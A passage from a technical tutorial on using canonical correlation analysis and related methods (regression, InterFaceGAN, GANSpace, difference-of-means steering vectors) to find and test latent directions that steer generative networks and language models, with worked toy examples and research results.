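The latent inputs of two networks may not correspond, which complicates the comparison. With normal inputs of equal spread, two equally good networks may differ by a rotation of the latent space, so their canonical directions can look completely different. The canonical correlations and output loadings don't depend on the rotation, so they are the quantities to compare. In the heartbeat generator, each input enters at a fixed time step, so one can also compare the input loadings after allowing for reversed signs.

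Someone who only wants to steer one network can skip this check, because they will use the directions only on that network. A general claim that LSTM generators control peaks through early noise needs support from several training runs, preferably more than two.

### Ridge and sparse CCA

When more samples are not available, or there are so many variables that even a large sample is too small, the usual response is to restrict the weights.

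Ridge CCA adds a constant $\kappa$ to the diagonal of each set's covariance matrix, replacing $S_{xx}$ with $S_{xx} + \kappa I$ and $S_{yy}$ with $S_{yy} + \kappa I$. This mainly affects combinations that hardly vary. For the earlier variate built from the difference between two measurements that correlate at 0.99, setting $\kappa = 0.1$ shrinks the weights from about ±7.1 to about ±2.1, which makes the difference less likely to enter the first pair.

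The method keeps every variable and always has a solution, even with fewer samples than variables. But the result now depends on the units, so one has to standardise the columns first. A very large $\kappa$ makes the covariance matrices irrelevant and turns the method into partial least squares, which tends to find stable but wrong directions.

Sparse CCA adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. The resulting short list of variables is easier to read, but the method assumes that only a few variables matter. That is plausible for the heartbeat network, where the first four of 96 time steps stood out, but doubtful for a network with normal latent inputs, where a feature may depend a little on every input. Ridge is the better default in that case, because sparse CCA would discard most of a real relation.

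Neither method guarantees a good result. Buenfil and Lila's 0.075 came from their own sparse method. On the same data, CCA with a ridge penalty on the behavioural measures reached 0.051 in cross-validation, and an older sparse method reached 0.027. The noise-ceiling formula doesn't apply to either kind of method, because a penalty limits how closely the weights can fit noise. Plain CCA on 150 measures and the 12 brain variables they used would have a ceiling of 0.49, far above their in-sample value of 0.259. For a penalised method, the analyst has to rely on held-out data and permutation tests that repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty.

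### ECCAR and the text embeddings

Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity*, developed a fast sparse method called ECCAR and tried it on the output of a language network. They revised the paper in 2026. Their method looks for a single table $B$, with one row per input and one column per measurement, that combines the weights and correlations of all the pairs:

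$$B = \sum_k \rho_k\, a_k b_k^\top$$

To find it, they turn CCA into a regression problem:

$$\min_B \; \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{1}{n} X B Y^\top - I_n \right\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |B_{ij}|$$

The matrix $XBY^\top/n$ has one row and one column per sample. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ scores how well the inputs of sample $i$ match the outputs of sample $j$. The target, the identity matrix $I_n$, has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first term rewards a table $B$ that gives high scores to inputs and outputs from the same sample and low scores to mismatched ones.

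Without the second term, this is ordinary CCA. Setting the slope of the first term to zero gives

$$S_{xx}\, B\, S_{yy} = S_{xy}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S_{xx}^{1/2} B\, S_{yy}^{1/2} = S_{xx}^{-1/2} S_{xy} S_{yy}^{-1/2} = M$$

which is the same matrix $M$ whose singular values are the canonical correlations. (Wu and colleagues divide by $n$ instead of $n-1$, which makes no difference here.)

The second term, the penalty, adds up the absolute values of all the entries of $B$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its strength. As $\lambda$ grows, more entries become exactly zero. If a whole row is zero, the corresponding input drops out of every pair. The algorithm alternates matrix multiplications with a step that moves every entry towards zero and sets the small ones to zero. Finally, one SVD separates $B$ into pairs, and a rescaling gives each variate a variance of 1. The regression doesn't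 require the number of pairs in advance.

Wu and colleagues prove that the error in $B$ is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_x s_y \log(p+q)}{n}}$$

where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the numbers of inputs and measurements that truly matter. The total number of variables enters only through its logarithm, so going from 1,000 variables to 2,000 raises this bound by just 5%. The proof assumes normal data and real sparsity. If every variable matters, $s_x s_y$ is huge and the guarantee is empty. ECCAR also tends to pick one variable from a group of strongly correlated ones and drop the rest, even if they all belong to the relation. A missing variable is therefore not necessarily an irrelevant one.

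In simulations with 400 samples, ECCAR recovered sparse relations with up to 1,000 variables per set, while competing methods failed from about 400 variables per set onwards. It was also 100 to 1,000 times faster than the methods with comparable theoretical guarantees when all of them used preset penalties. Its advantage was less clear on real data. For 46 brain samples with 300 gene measurements and 500 DNA measurements, ECCAR had the smallest held-out error and a held-out correlation of 0.40. One version of an older sparse method had a larger error but a higher correlation, 0.48. Another method overfit the small sample, and its held-out correlation was about −0.35.

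The language experiment used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of articles from discussion groups on 20 topics. A network called all-mpnet-base-v2 turned each article into an embedding, a list of 750 numbers meant to be similar for texts with similar meanings. These numbers were one set of variables. The other was the article's word frequencies, weighted so that words common to most articles count for less. Wu and colleagues wanted to use words to explain the embedding, because its individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

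In the analysis they describe most fully, they looked for ten pairs using 3,000 articles and 1,000 words. That is fewer than two articles per variable. With this much data, plain CCA would have a noise ceiling of 0.91, so they needed to restrict the weights in some way.

Several of the resulting directions were easy to interpret. The fourth separated articles on computer hardware, with words such as "disk" and "scsi", from articles on operating systems and graphics, with words such as "windows" and "version". The fifth separated discussions of guns and general policy from discussions of Middle Eastern politics. Plots of the variates showed streaks that matched the articles' topics. Two older sparse methods gave more mixed plots. A third, called SAR, found much the same structure as ECCAR and sometimes had a slightly lower held-out error, but it took 100 to almost 1,000 times as long.

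The agreement between ECCAR and SAR makes it less likely that the directions are an artifact of one algorithm. The held-out error supports the fit as a whole, but the main text doesn't give a held-out correlation for each direction, so a reader can't tell whether the fifth is as reliable as the first. Wu and colleagues suggest choosing the number of pairs by looking for a gap in the singular values or by shuffling rows. Comparing each singular value with the shuffled value of the same rank has the flaw described above and may accept too many pairs.

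The experiment also doesn't establish cause and effect, because it observes existing articles without altering them. A high weight on "scsi" may mean that the network responds to that word, or only that articles containing it also use other words about hardware. Replacing the word in a few hundred articles and recomputing their embeddings would separate these explanations, but Wu and colleagues don't report such a test. They also didn't steer anything. The network produces embeddings, not text, so a second network would have to turn embeddings back into articles for a move along the fourth direction to change what someone reads.

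## Steering outputs along canonical directions

Steering a generator $G$ means adding a step of size $s$ along a canonical direction $d$ to a latent vector $z$, then generating the output $G(z + sd)$. The canonical pair predicts how the output measurements should change on average. Testing that prediction requires many starting points, because a step that raises the peak of one heartbeat may have little effect on the peak of another.

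### Starting from many random inputs

The procedure has five steps:

1. Scale the canonical direction to length 1, so that $s$ is the distance moved.
2. Draw about 1,000 new latent vectors.
3. For each one, generate outputs at a range of steps, such as −3 to 3, including 0. Keep the class label and any other random input fixed.
4. Compute every output measurement, including those that should stay the same.
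5. Subtract each measurement's value at $s = 0$ for the same latent vector. Plot the average change against $s$, together with the range that contains the middle 80% of starting points.

The subtraction removes differences that existed before steering. In the toy generator, $y_1$ has a standard deviation of 1.41, so comparing 100 steered outputs with 100 unrelated ones would estimate the average change in $y_1$ with a standard error of 0.2. When both sets use the same starting points, every output shows the same change in $y_1$ and the standard error is zero.

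The 2019 heartbeat test fed multiples of the loadings to the generator on their own, which amounts to starting from a vector of zeros every time. The toy generator shows what this can hide. Its second measurement is $y_2 = z_1 + (z_3^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$, so adding $s$ to $z_3$ changes $y_2$ by

$$\frac{2 z_3 s + s^2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Increasing $z_3$ can raise or lower $y_2$, depending on where $z_3$ starts, so testing only from a vector of zeros makes $z_3$ look like a better control than it is. From zeros, a step of 1 raises $y_2$ by 0.71, and larger steps raise it further. From random starting points, the average rise is still 0.71, but $y_2$ falls whenever $z_3$ starts below −0.5, which happens 31% of the time.

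### Side effects

Moving along a canonical direction can change more than one output feature. In the toy generator, a step $s$ along the first canonical direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, adds $0.71s$ to both $z_1$ and $z_2$. This raises $y_1$ by $1.41s$ and $y_2$ by $0.71s$, although $y_2$ has a canonical weight of 0 in the first canonical pair.

If the inputs are independent with variance 1, a step of 1 along the direction of pair $k$ changes measurement $j$ by its cross-loading $\rho_k \ell_{jk}$ times its standard deviation. The cross-loadings here are 1 and 0.5, and both measurements have a standard deviation of 1.41, so they change by 1.41 and 0.71. A canonical direction therefore changes one measurement alone only if all the others have loadings of zero.

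To move $y_1$ alone, one can work from the regression slopes. Regressing each measurement on the three inputs gives one row of slopes per measurement:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A step $d$ changes the measurements by $Bd$, to the extent that the slopes describe the generator. Raising $y_1$ by 1 without changing $y_2$ requires $d_1 + d_2 = 1$ and $d_1 = 0$, so $d_2 = 1$. $d_3$ can take any value, but the shortest step has $d_3 = 0$, so the direction is $(0, 1, 0)$.

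The general recipe is to list the desired changes in a vector $t$ and multiply by the pseudo-inverse of the slope matrix:

$$d = B^{+} t, \qquad B^{+} = B^\top (B B^\top)^{-1}$$

The second formula holds if no row of $B$ is a weighted sum of the others. For $t = (1, 0)$ the recipe returns $(0, 1, 0)$, and for $t = (0, 1)$ it returns $(1, -1, 0)$, which changes only $y_2$.

Changing one feature while holding the others fixed takes a longer step. Raising $y_1$ by 1 takes a step of 0.71 along the canonical direction, but a step of 1 along $(0, 1, 0)$, which isolates $y_1$. If the slope rows of two measurements meet at an angle $\theta$, holding one measurement fixed multiplies the shortest step needed to change the other by $1/\sin\theta$. This factor is 7.1 for two near-duplicate measurements that depend linearly on the inputs and correlate at 0.99. The recipe still gives an answer in that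 case, but the step would probably leave the range in which the generator works.

No suitable direction exists when the target's slopes are a weighted sum of the slopes of the measurements to be held fixed. For example, if the minimum of a heartbeat always follows the maximum, the interval between them cannot lengthen while both times stay fixed. The recipe also cannot move a target that depends only on $z_3^2$, because its slopes are zero.

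Software usually returns a compromise in these cases without a warning. If a user tried to lengthen the interval by 1 while keeping the times of the maximum and minimum fixed, the software would move the maximum earlier by a third and the minimum later by a third, so the interval would grow by only two thirds. The user can detect this problem before steering by comparing $Bd$ with $t$.

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, used a version of this idea on faces. Moving a face along their age direction also tended to make it male. When they subtracted the age direction's component along the gender direction, faces aged without changing gender. In the toy generator, the same subtraction turns $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ into a multiple of $(0, 1, 0)$.

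Subtracting the eyeglasses component from the age direction failed on StyleGAN's intermediate vectors. The two directions were already almost perpendicular, so there was hardly anything to subtract, yet moving along the age direction still added eyeglasses. One therefore has to measure side effects on the steered outputs, even when the directions are almost perpendicular.

Pham and colleagues stepped along the slopes of the target score, so every other score changed in proportion to the overlap between its slopes and the target's. Their penalty on similar directions reduced these side effects but did not remove them. With the penalty, making one man look younger also raised his "oval face" score from 0.34 to 0.53. The penalty also changes the fitted slopes, so they may describe the generator less accurately. The pseudo-inverse keeps the best-fitting slopes and changes only the step.

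### Correlated inputs

When the inputs are correlated, weights and loadings point in different directions, and the weights better describe what the network does. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ correlate at 0.9, one feature depends only on $x_1$, and another depends only on $x_2$. For the first feature alone, the weights are proportional to $(1, 0)$ and the loadings to $(1, 0.9)$. A step along the weights changes only the first feature, while a step along the loadings also changes the second, by 0.9 units for every unit of change in the first.

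Brain researchers often get the opposite advice. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two recording channels. One picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the weights are $(1, -1)$, even though the second channel contains none of the signal. Multiplying the weights by the channels' covariance matrix gives a multiple of $(1, 0)$, which shows where the signal appears. For standardised variables, this product gives the loadings.

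The advice differs because the brain signal causes the recordings, whereas a generator's inputs cause its output. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) similarly favours covariance-based directions over classifier weights for locating concepts in a network's activations. Those activations respond to a concept in the network's input, so they are effects, like the brain recordings.

There is still a good argument for paying attention to the covariance. The step $(1, 0)$ pulls apart two inputs that normally move together, so the generator may handle the result badly. To measure how unusual a step is, one can replace its ordinary length with

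$$\sqrt{d^\top S_{xx}^{-1} d}$$

By this measure, $(1, 0)$ has size 2.3 and $(1, 0.9)$ has size 1. The smallest step that raises the first feature by 1 is now the one along the loadings, which also raises the second feature by 0.9.

A reasonable solution is to let the slopes determine which steps are acceptable and use the covariance only to choose among them:

$$d = S_{xx} B^\top (B S_{xx} B^\top)^{-1} t$$

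If $B$ has a row for each feature and $t$ sets the change in the second to zero, the formula returns $(1, 0)$, the only step that meets both constraints. If $B$ includes only the first feature, it returns $(1, 0.9)$. The analyst therefore has to list every feature that should stay fixed, because the step may change any feature left out. For independent inputs with equal variance, the formula reduces to the pseudo-inverse.

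### Choosing the step size

Steering can push uniformly distributed inputs outside their training range. In a simplified heartbeat generator where only the first four time steps matter, each equally, a steering step of 1 adds 0.5 to each of those four inputs. Any input that started above 0.5 then exceeds 1, the maximum in training. This happens to at least one of the four inputs in 68% of traces.

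Clipping the values at 1 keeps them in range, but a quarter of the affected inputs are then exactly 1. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) examined a testing tool that repeatedly adds noise to normally distributed inputs and then clips them. Clipping made the inputs' distribution visibly non-normal, which the paper gives as a likely reason for the worse images.

*Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (Bodin, Stere et al., 2024) describes a gentler method, which converts each uniform input to the normal value with the same rank, does the arithmetic on the normal scale and converts the result back. A step of 0.5 on that scale moves an input from 0 to 0.38 but from 0.90 only to 0.97, and no step can move it out of range. A straight step on one scale is curved on the other, so it makes sense to run the CCA on the converted inputs as well.

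Normally distributed inputs are unbounded, but nearly all latent vectors have about the same length, as with the heartbeat generator's uniform inputs. With $D$ independent inputs of variance 1, the typical length is $\sqrt{D}$, or 22.6 for 512 inputs, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

A latent vector much longer or shorter than is typical can ruin the output. The midpoint between two random normal vectors has only about 71% of the typical length. When Bodin and colleagues moved in straight lines between the latent vectors of 1,250 pairs of photographs, a classifier recognised the correct object in 3.9% of the resulting images. With their correction, the classifier recognised it in 67.4%.

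Smaller departures matter too. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) shows that longer latent vectors give more detailed images in one image model, even when their lengths stay within the usual range. A step that changes the length can therefore change the level of detail as a side effect. Rescaling after the step prevents this:

$$z' = \lVert z \rVert \, \frac{z + sd}{\lVert z + sd \rVert}$$

With 512 inputs and a step of 3, rescaling makes only a small correction, because the step raises the average length of the input vector from 22.6 to just 22.8. In the toy generator, rescaling would do more harm than good, because the length of a vector of three normal inputs varies so much that there is no typical length to preserve.

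A latent vector of normal length can still produce a bad image. Bodin and colleagues gave two image models latent vectors of the most likely length but with all entries equal, and neither model produced a proper image. The vector's position along the steering direction, $d^\top z$, also matters. For a random latent vector, this position has a standard deviation of 1. Shen and colleagues calculated that with 512 inputs its absolute value exceeds 5 less than once in a million draws. They used 5 as their limit, and faces edited beyond it no longer looked like the same person.

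A check on a latent vector's length alone would miss an extreme position along one canonical direction. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* counts a latent vector as abnormal if its squared length is above the 99th percentile, which is about 589 for 512 inputs. An average starting point reaches that threshold only after a step of 8.8. It is therefore safer to keep the final position along the direction, $d^\top z + s$, between about −3 and 3, so the size of the allowed step depends on the starting point.

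*Noise-Level Diffusion Guidance* (2025) describes a similar problem with an editing method that works in repeated steps. A picture of a bus looked best after about ten steps and a picture of a man after only one, because the steps for the picture of the man were much longer. Capping the step length improved the pictures of the man and left those of the bus unchanged.

Some methods replace the straight line with a curve because, as *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) notes, straight paths can lead into regions where latent vectors are rare. But when *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (Jahanian, Chai and Isola, 2019) compared straight and curved paths for zooming in and out of images, the straight paths kept the images more realistic, though they fell short of the intended zoom.

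### How steering fails

The simplest failure is saturation, where further steps have no effect. Jahanian and colleagues could enlarge a generated Persian cat only up to a point. In the heartbeat generator, the last layer limits every output to between 0 and 1, so a peak already at 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05.

Saturation often starts earlier for features that vary little in the training data. Jahanian and colleagues sampled 100 image classes for each kind of change. The more a feature varied among the real photographs in a class, the further they could shift it, with correlations from 0.28 for horizontal position to 0.59 for brightness. They could turn red sports cars blue but not fire engines, most of which are red in the training photographs. An average over all classes can hide such differences, so plotting each class separately is useful.

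Large steps can also distort the outputs. When Jahanian and colleagues tried to shift objects vertically by more than about 150 pixels, the images became unrealistic and a standard measure of image quality worsened sharply. The images grew more alike as the steps got larger. An analyst can look for this by checking whether steered outputs become more similar to one another, even if each looks acceptable by itself.

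Some flaws in an output can be predicted before generating it. *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2024) scores a latent vector by how densely populated its region of latent space is. When the researchers turned generated faces to the side, low scores coincided with visible flaws.

Averages can hide reversals, where steering moves the target the wrong way from some starting points. Reversals are common in language models, where steering usually means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations while it processes text. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested seven ways of writing the examples used to compute these vectors. All seven moved the average in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of individual samples moved the opposite way. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, about half of the samples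 moved the opposite way.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why steering is unreliable in Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, using 36 sets of questions about its behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the individual examples used to build a vector pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for some behaviours. The toy generator's $z_3$ fails for a similar reason, because the effect of a step depends on where it starts.

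### What a convincing test reports

Anyone who claims to have found a control should report at least five things:

- the average change in the target per step, and the share of starting points where it moved the wrong way
- the change in every other measurement
- the effect of random directions of the same length
- the effect of the best single input, moved by the same distance
- the quality of the outputs at each step

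The table gives some of these figures for the toy generator, with steps of 1 and −1 from random starting points.

| Direction | Average change in $y_1$, step 1 | Average change in $y_2$, step 1 | Average change in $y_2$, step −1 | Outputs where $y_2$ falls at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First canonical direction | 1.41 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0% |
| $z_1$ alone | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0% |
| $z_2$ alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
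| $z_3$ alone | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 31% |

In the table, $z_1$ is clearly the best choice for raising $y_2$, ahead of the first canonical direction. The reversed step and the share of outputs that fall both show a problem with $z_3$, which looks as good as the first canonical direction if one reads only the average at step 1.

When a generator has many inputs, even a badly estimated direction may easily have a larger effect than a random one. If the response is linear, a random direction typically has $1/\sqrt{D}$ of the effect of the best direction, where $D$ is the number of inputs. This is 58% in the toy generator and only 10% with 96 inputs.

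The best single input is often a harder baseline for a canonical direction to beat. If changing that input alone works nearly as well, it is preferable because it is simpler. In the simplified heartbeat generator, where four inputs are equally important, changing one input achieves half the effect of a step of the same size along the best direction. A step of 1 along that direction also moves each input by only 0.5, so it is less likely to push any one of them far outside its range.

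The choice of starting points also needs reporting. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting The Latent Space of GANs*, applied the same step to eight faces and found that all eight changed in the same way. But they had picked the starting points by hand to get realistic images, so the result gives little indication of how often the step would fail on an ordinary random input.

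Quality matters when comparing directions, because one direction can produce a larger change than another simply by damaging the output more. Jahanian and colleagues therefore set a quality limit and measured how far they could shift each feature without crossing it.

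## Other ways to find directions that change the output

Most people who steer trained networks don't use CCA. For GANs and speech networks, the best-known alternatives date from 2019 and 2020, when GANs were the usual image generators. Current work on steering mostly concerns language models. Several of these methods are closely related to CCA, and some give the same direction as CCA under certain conditions.

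### Changing one input at a time

The most direct method is to change one latent number, hold the others fixed and look at the output. Li and colleagues did this in 2020 with a GAN that turns 100 latent numbers into small pictures of clothing from ten classes. They needed a latent vector to start from and a pretrained classifier that gives the probability $S$ of each class. For a given input and class, the steps are:

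1. Raise the input in $m$ equal steps, then lower it from the start in $m$ equal steps, generating a picture each time.
2. Record the classifier's score for the class at every step.
3. Average the change per step in each direction, drop the signs and take the mean of the two averages.
4. Repeat for every input and rank the results.

The intermediate scores cancel in step 3, so only the two end points matter. After correcting what looks like a slip in the printed indices, the result is

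$$\frac{|S^{m} - S^{0}| + |S^{-m} - S^{0}|}{2m}$$

This method drops the signs, so it can find effects that CCA misses, such as the effect of $z_3$ on $y_2$ in the toy generator. But the result depends on the starting point. If $z_3$ starts at 1 and moves down by 2, it ends at −1, where $y_2$ has the same value as at the start, so that half of the score would be zero even though $y_2$ fell and rose on the way.

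Li and colleagues found that only a few inputs had a large effect on each class. Their second procedure adjusts weights on all 100 inputs at once to change the class score as much as possible, then keeps the inputs with the largest weights. The two procedures selected largely the same inputs, with an average overlap of 0.75 and a range from 0.4 for coats to 1 for sandals.

A feature may depend on many inputs even when the list of important ones is short. If a feature depends on a random direction in 100 dimensions, the largest weight will typically be about 0.27 and the median about 0.07, so a few inputs will stand out by chance. The top five will account for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length, so moving just those five achieves about half the effect of an equally long step along the full direction.

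### Fitting a plane to one measurement

When the feature is a number, regression gives a direction immediately. Tits, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Visualization and Interpretation of Latent Spaces for Controlling Expressive Speech Synthesis*, used it on about 18,000 sentences that one actor had recorded in eight styles, such as sad, whispering and old man. A network condensed each recording into an embedding of eight numbers. They then did the following for each audio feature:

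1. Compute the feature, such as the median pitch, for every recording.
2. Find the weighted sum of the eight numbers that best predicts it.
3. Correlate the predictions with the actual values.
4. Take the weights as the direction in which the feature rises fastest.

*A Methodology for Controlling the Emotional Expressiveness in Synthetic Speech* (Tits, 2019) describes the version with two numbers, $x$ and $y$. The prediction is then a plane, pitch = $ax + by + c$, and the predicted pitch rises fastest in the direction $(a, b)$.

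This is CCA with a single output measurement, so the correlations in step 3 are canonical correlations. For embeddings from a speech synthesiser, they were 0.79 for median pitch and 0.89 for the slope of the sound spectrum below 500 hertz. Tits and colleagues list 14 features that correlated above 0.5 in all three networks they compared, and for the synthesiser these correlations averaged 0.71. With eight inputs and 18,000 recordings, chance would produce a correlation of about 0.02. When they reduced each embedding to two numbers to draw a map, the best average fell to 0.61.

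Four of the 14 features measure pitch, as a mean and three percentiles. Fitting a separate regression for each gives four directions that probably point roughly the same way. CCA on all the features together would probably combine most of this variation in one pair.

The larger problem is that the correlations come from recordings, not synthetic speech. The recording determines the embedding, so a high correlation doesn't prove that changing the embedding will raise the pitch of the synthesised speech. Tits and colleagues left testing this to future work. One could test it by drawing new embeddings, synthesising speech from them and measuring its pitch.

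### Drawing a boundary between two groups

Some features have no natural scale, only a yes or a no. Shen and colleagues designed InterFaceGAN for such cases and applied it to five attributes of generated faces: pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. The method has three steps:

1. Generate many random faces and score each one with an attribute classifier.
2. Train a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between the latent vectors of faces with the attribute and those without it.
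3. Move latent vectors at right angles to the boundary.

Each boundary correctly classified at least 95.6% of the faces with clear attributes. On 480,000 random faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the boundary divides the faces in half, these two accuracies correspond to correlations of about 0.71 and 0.95.

Human judgement can replace the classifier. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 flawed pictures by hand and trained a boundary for quality in the same way. Moving along the resulting direction repaired some of the flaws.

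CCA can also handle a yes-or-no attribute if the analyst enters it as a column of zeros and ones. The canonical direction is then proportional to

$$S_{xx}^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average latent vector of faces with the attribute and $\mu_0$ the average of those without. For independent inputs with equal variance, $S_{xx}$ only rescales the result. CCA, regression and simply subtracting one average from the other then all give the same direction. A support vector machine may give a slightly different one, because it relies mainly on the cases near the boundary.

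InterFaceGAN finds each attribute's direction separately, so overlap between attributes shows up only afterwards. The gender and eyeglasses directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52, and the scores for the two attributes had a correlation of 0.47. These two numbers would be equal if both scores were linear in the latent vector, so their closeness suggests that a linear description works fairly well here.

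### Principal components

*GANSpace* uses PCA, which ranks directions by how much a single set of numbers varies along them, so nobody has to choose a feature in advance.

Applying PCA to the raw noise would not work. If every input is independent and has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance along any direction $a$ of length 1 is

$$a^\top (\sigma^2 I)\, a = \sigma^2$$

No direction in the latent space varies more than any other, so PCA has nothing to rank. Software would still return a ranked list, but the order would be due to chance. In a sample of 10,000 latent vectors with 512 inputs each, the first component would have about 2.5 times the variance of the last, and a new sample would give different components. The calculation doesn't involve the generator, so the same latent vectors would give the same components for a network that makes faces and one that makes cars. CCA doesn't have this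 problem because it also uses the output measurements, which distinguish the directions.

*GANSpace* therefore applies PCA inside the network, where training has made some directions vary more than others. For StyleGAN, the steps are:

1. Draw many noise vectors and compute the intermediate vector $w$ for each.
2. Apply PCA to the $w$ vectors.
3. Add a multiple of one component to the $w$ of an image, look at the result and name the change.

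BigGAN, another image generator, has no intermediate vector of this kind, so the method applies PCA to the activations of the first linear layer and uses regression to find the noise direction that matches each component. When the noise has equal variance, CCA would give the same direction if the component's coordinate were the only output measurement.

The first 20 or so components controlled large changes, such as viewpoint and layout. In StyleGAN2, the first 100 were enough to describe an image's overall appearance, and the other 412 made only subtle differences. But PCA finds directions of high variation, and a single direction may change several features. For faces, the second component turned the head and changed the apparent gender, while the third affected rotation, age, gender and background. Applying the second component to only the first three layers mostly just turned the head.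 Even with such restrictions, some features still changed together. For example, making a car sportier tended to put it on an open road.

Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, also found that *GANSpace* directions could be highly entangled. They replaced PCA with independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding statistically independent components. On StyleGAN2, they judged the changes to be cleaner and more varied, especially with 100 components instead of 20. The distance between the original and edited images, where lower is better, was 25.48 with 20 ICA components, 20.13 with 100, and 25.26 with PCA.

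That distance is weak evidence of cleaner control, because an edit that barely changes the image also scores well. The claim depends mainly on visual inspection of the images. On a smaller GAN, ICA and PCA had almost the same distance, and adding more ICA components helped only slightly.

### Steering vectors in language models

The most common recipe for a steering vector, the fixed vector that one adds to a language model's activations, takes the difference between two averages. Braun applied it to 36 behaviours as follows:

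1. Collect multiple-choice questions with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. For short-sightedness, a question might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.
2. Run the model on each question twice, once with each answer filled in, and record the activations at layer 13 of 32.
3. Average the activations for each kind of answer and subtract one average from the other.
4. Multiply the resulting vector by a chosen strength and add it to the same layer while the model answers new questions.

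About 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets, but stable vectors did not always work. Depending on the behaviour, 3% to 50% of the test answers moved in the wrong direction.

The difference of means is the same as the CCA direction for raw noise, but generally not for activations, because activations correlate with one another. For activations, the difference of means corresponds to the canonical loadings, apart from scaling. The canonical weights correspond to linear discriminant analysis, which also accounts for the correlations.

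In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often steering works in open-ended text. They generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. An answer counted as a success if it showed the concept and still responded sensibly to the prompt. With difference-of-means vectors, only 16% to 22% of answers succeeded.

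These averages include strengths that were far too low or too high, so a well-chosen strength would do better. Steering often had no visible effect when it was weak and made the text incoherent when it was strong, and the best strength varied by concept. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were the hardest to control, with success rates of 9% to 12%. Fan and colleagues could predict the outcome from the activations during the first few words, with a score of about 0.7 out of 1 on new concepts.

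### What predicts success

Braun found that steering works better when the activations for the two kinds of answer are clearly separated along the steering vector. The measure of separation is

$$d' = \frac{\text{distance between the two group means}}{\text{typical standard deviation within a group}}$$

With groups of equal size, $d'$ is another way to express the correlation between position along the vector and the group label. That correlation equals $d'/\sqrt{d'^2 + 4}$, so a $d'$ of 2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.71.

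*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested a similar ratio on six models and 38 datasets. The ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the models responded to steering. On artificial data with a known true direction, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction. This suggests that steering often fails because the estimated direction is wrong, but the paper didn't test whether better separation causes better steering.

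Separation can also help choose a layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 layers at five strengths each for five behaviours in three models. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ achieved a median of 83% of the best possible improvement. Trying the top three layers raised this to 97% and took 15 runs instead of 110. In open-ended text, the top three achieved 90% to 100%, depending on which words' activations were averaged.

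Predicting individual answers was much harder. Hundia and colleagues checked which side of the midpoint an answer's activations fell on. In multiple-choice tests, for behaviours with a $d'$ between 5 and 10, this check almost always showed whether the model had chosen the answer with the behaviour. Its accuracy was close to chance for behaviours with a $d'$ between 1.7 and 2.5, even though those values correspond to correlations of 0.65 to 0.78, which many people would call strong. Overfitting may explain part of this result, because each vector had thousands of entries but came from 300 questions. In open-ended text, the check was unreliable even for some well-separated behaviours.

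A concept can also be easy to detect but impossible to steer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a simple classifier on a small model's activations. The classifier recognised the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering the early layers had no effect on the output. Billa predicted steering success better by applying the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations and checking whether it produced the right word. In tests with 24 concepts on five models, this check's highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

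Part of that correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are close to zero. Without those concepts, the correlation was only about 0.5 on two of the smaller models. The method also works only for answers that are a single word or part of one. But it did identify a layer at which Billa could redirect sentences about London to Paris, while the same change in the middle layer, a common default, had no effect.

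Other papers examine why one vector doesn't suit every case. *Curveball Steering* (2026) divides activations into clusters and computes a separate vector for each. These local vectors differ considerably from the overall vector, so the overall vector is a compromise between them. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that the effect of steering can vary between samples even if every concept corresponds to a straight direction, because the directions of different concepts need not be at right angles.

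### What carries over to CCA

Billa's result is a reason not to assume that the directions CCA finds in recorded activations control the output. The input text affects both a model's activations and its answer, so the two can correlate even if changing the activations along a CCA direction doesn't change the answer. Randomly drawn latent vectors avoid this problem, but with recorded activations, only an experiment that changes them can show whether a direction controls the output.

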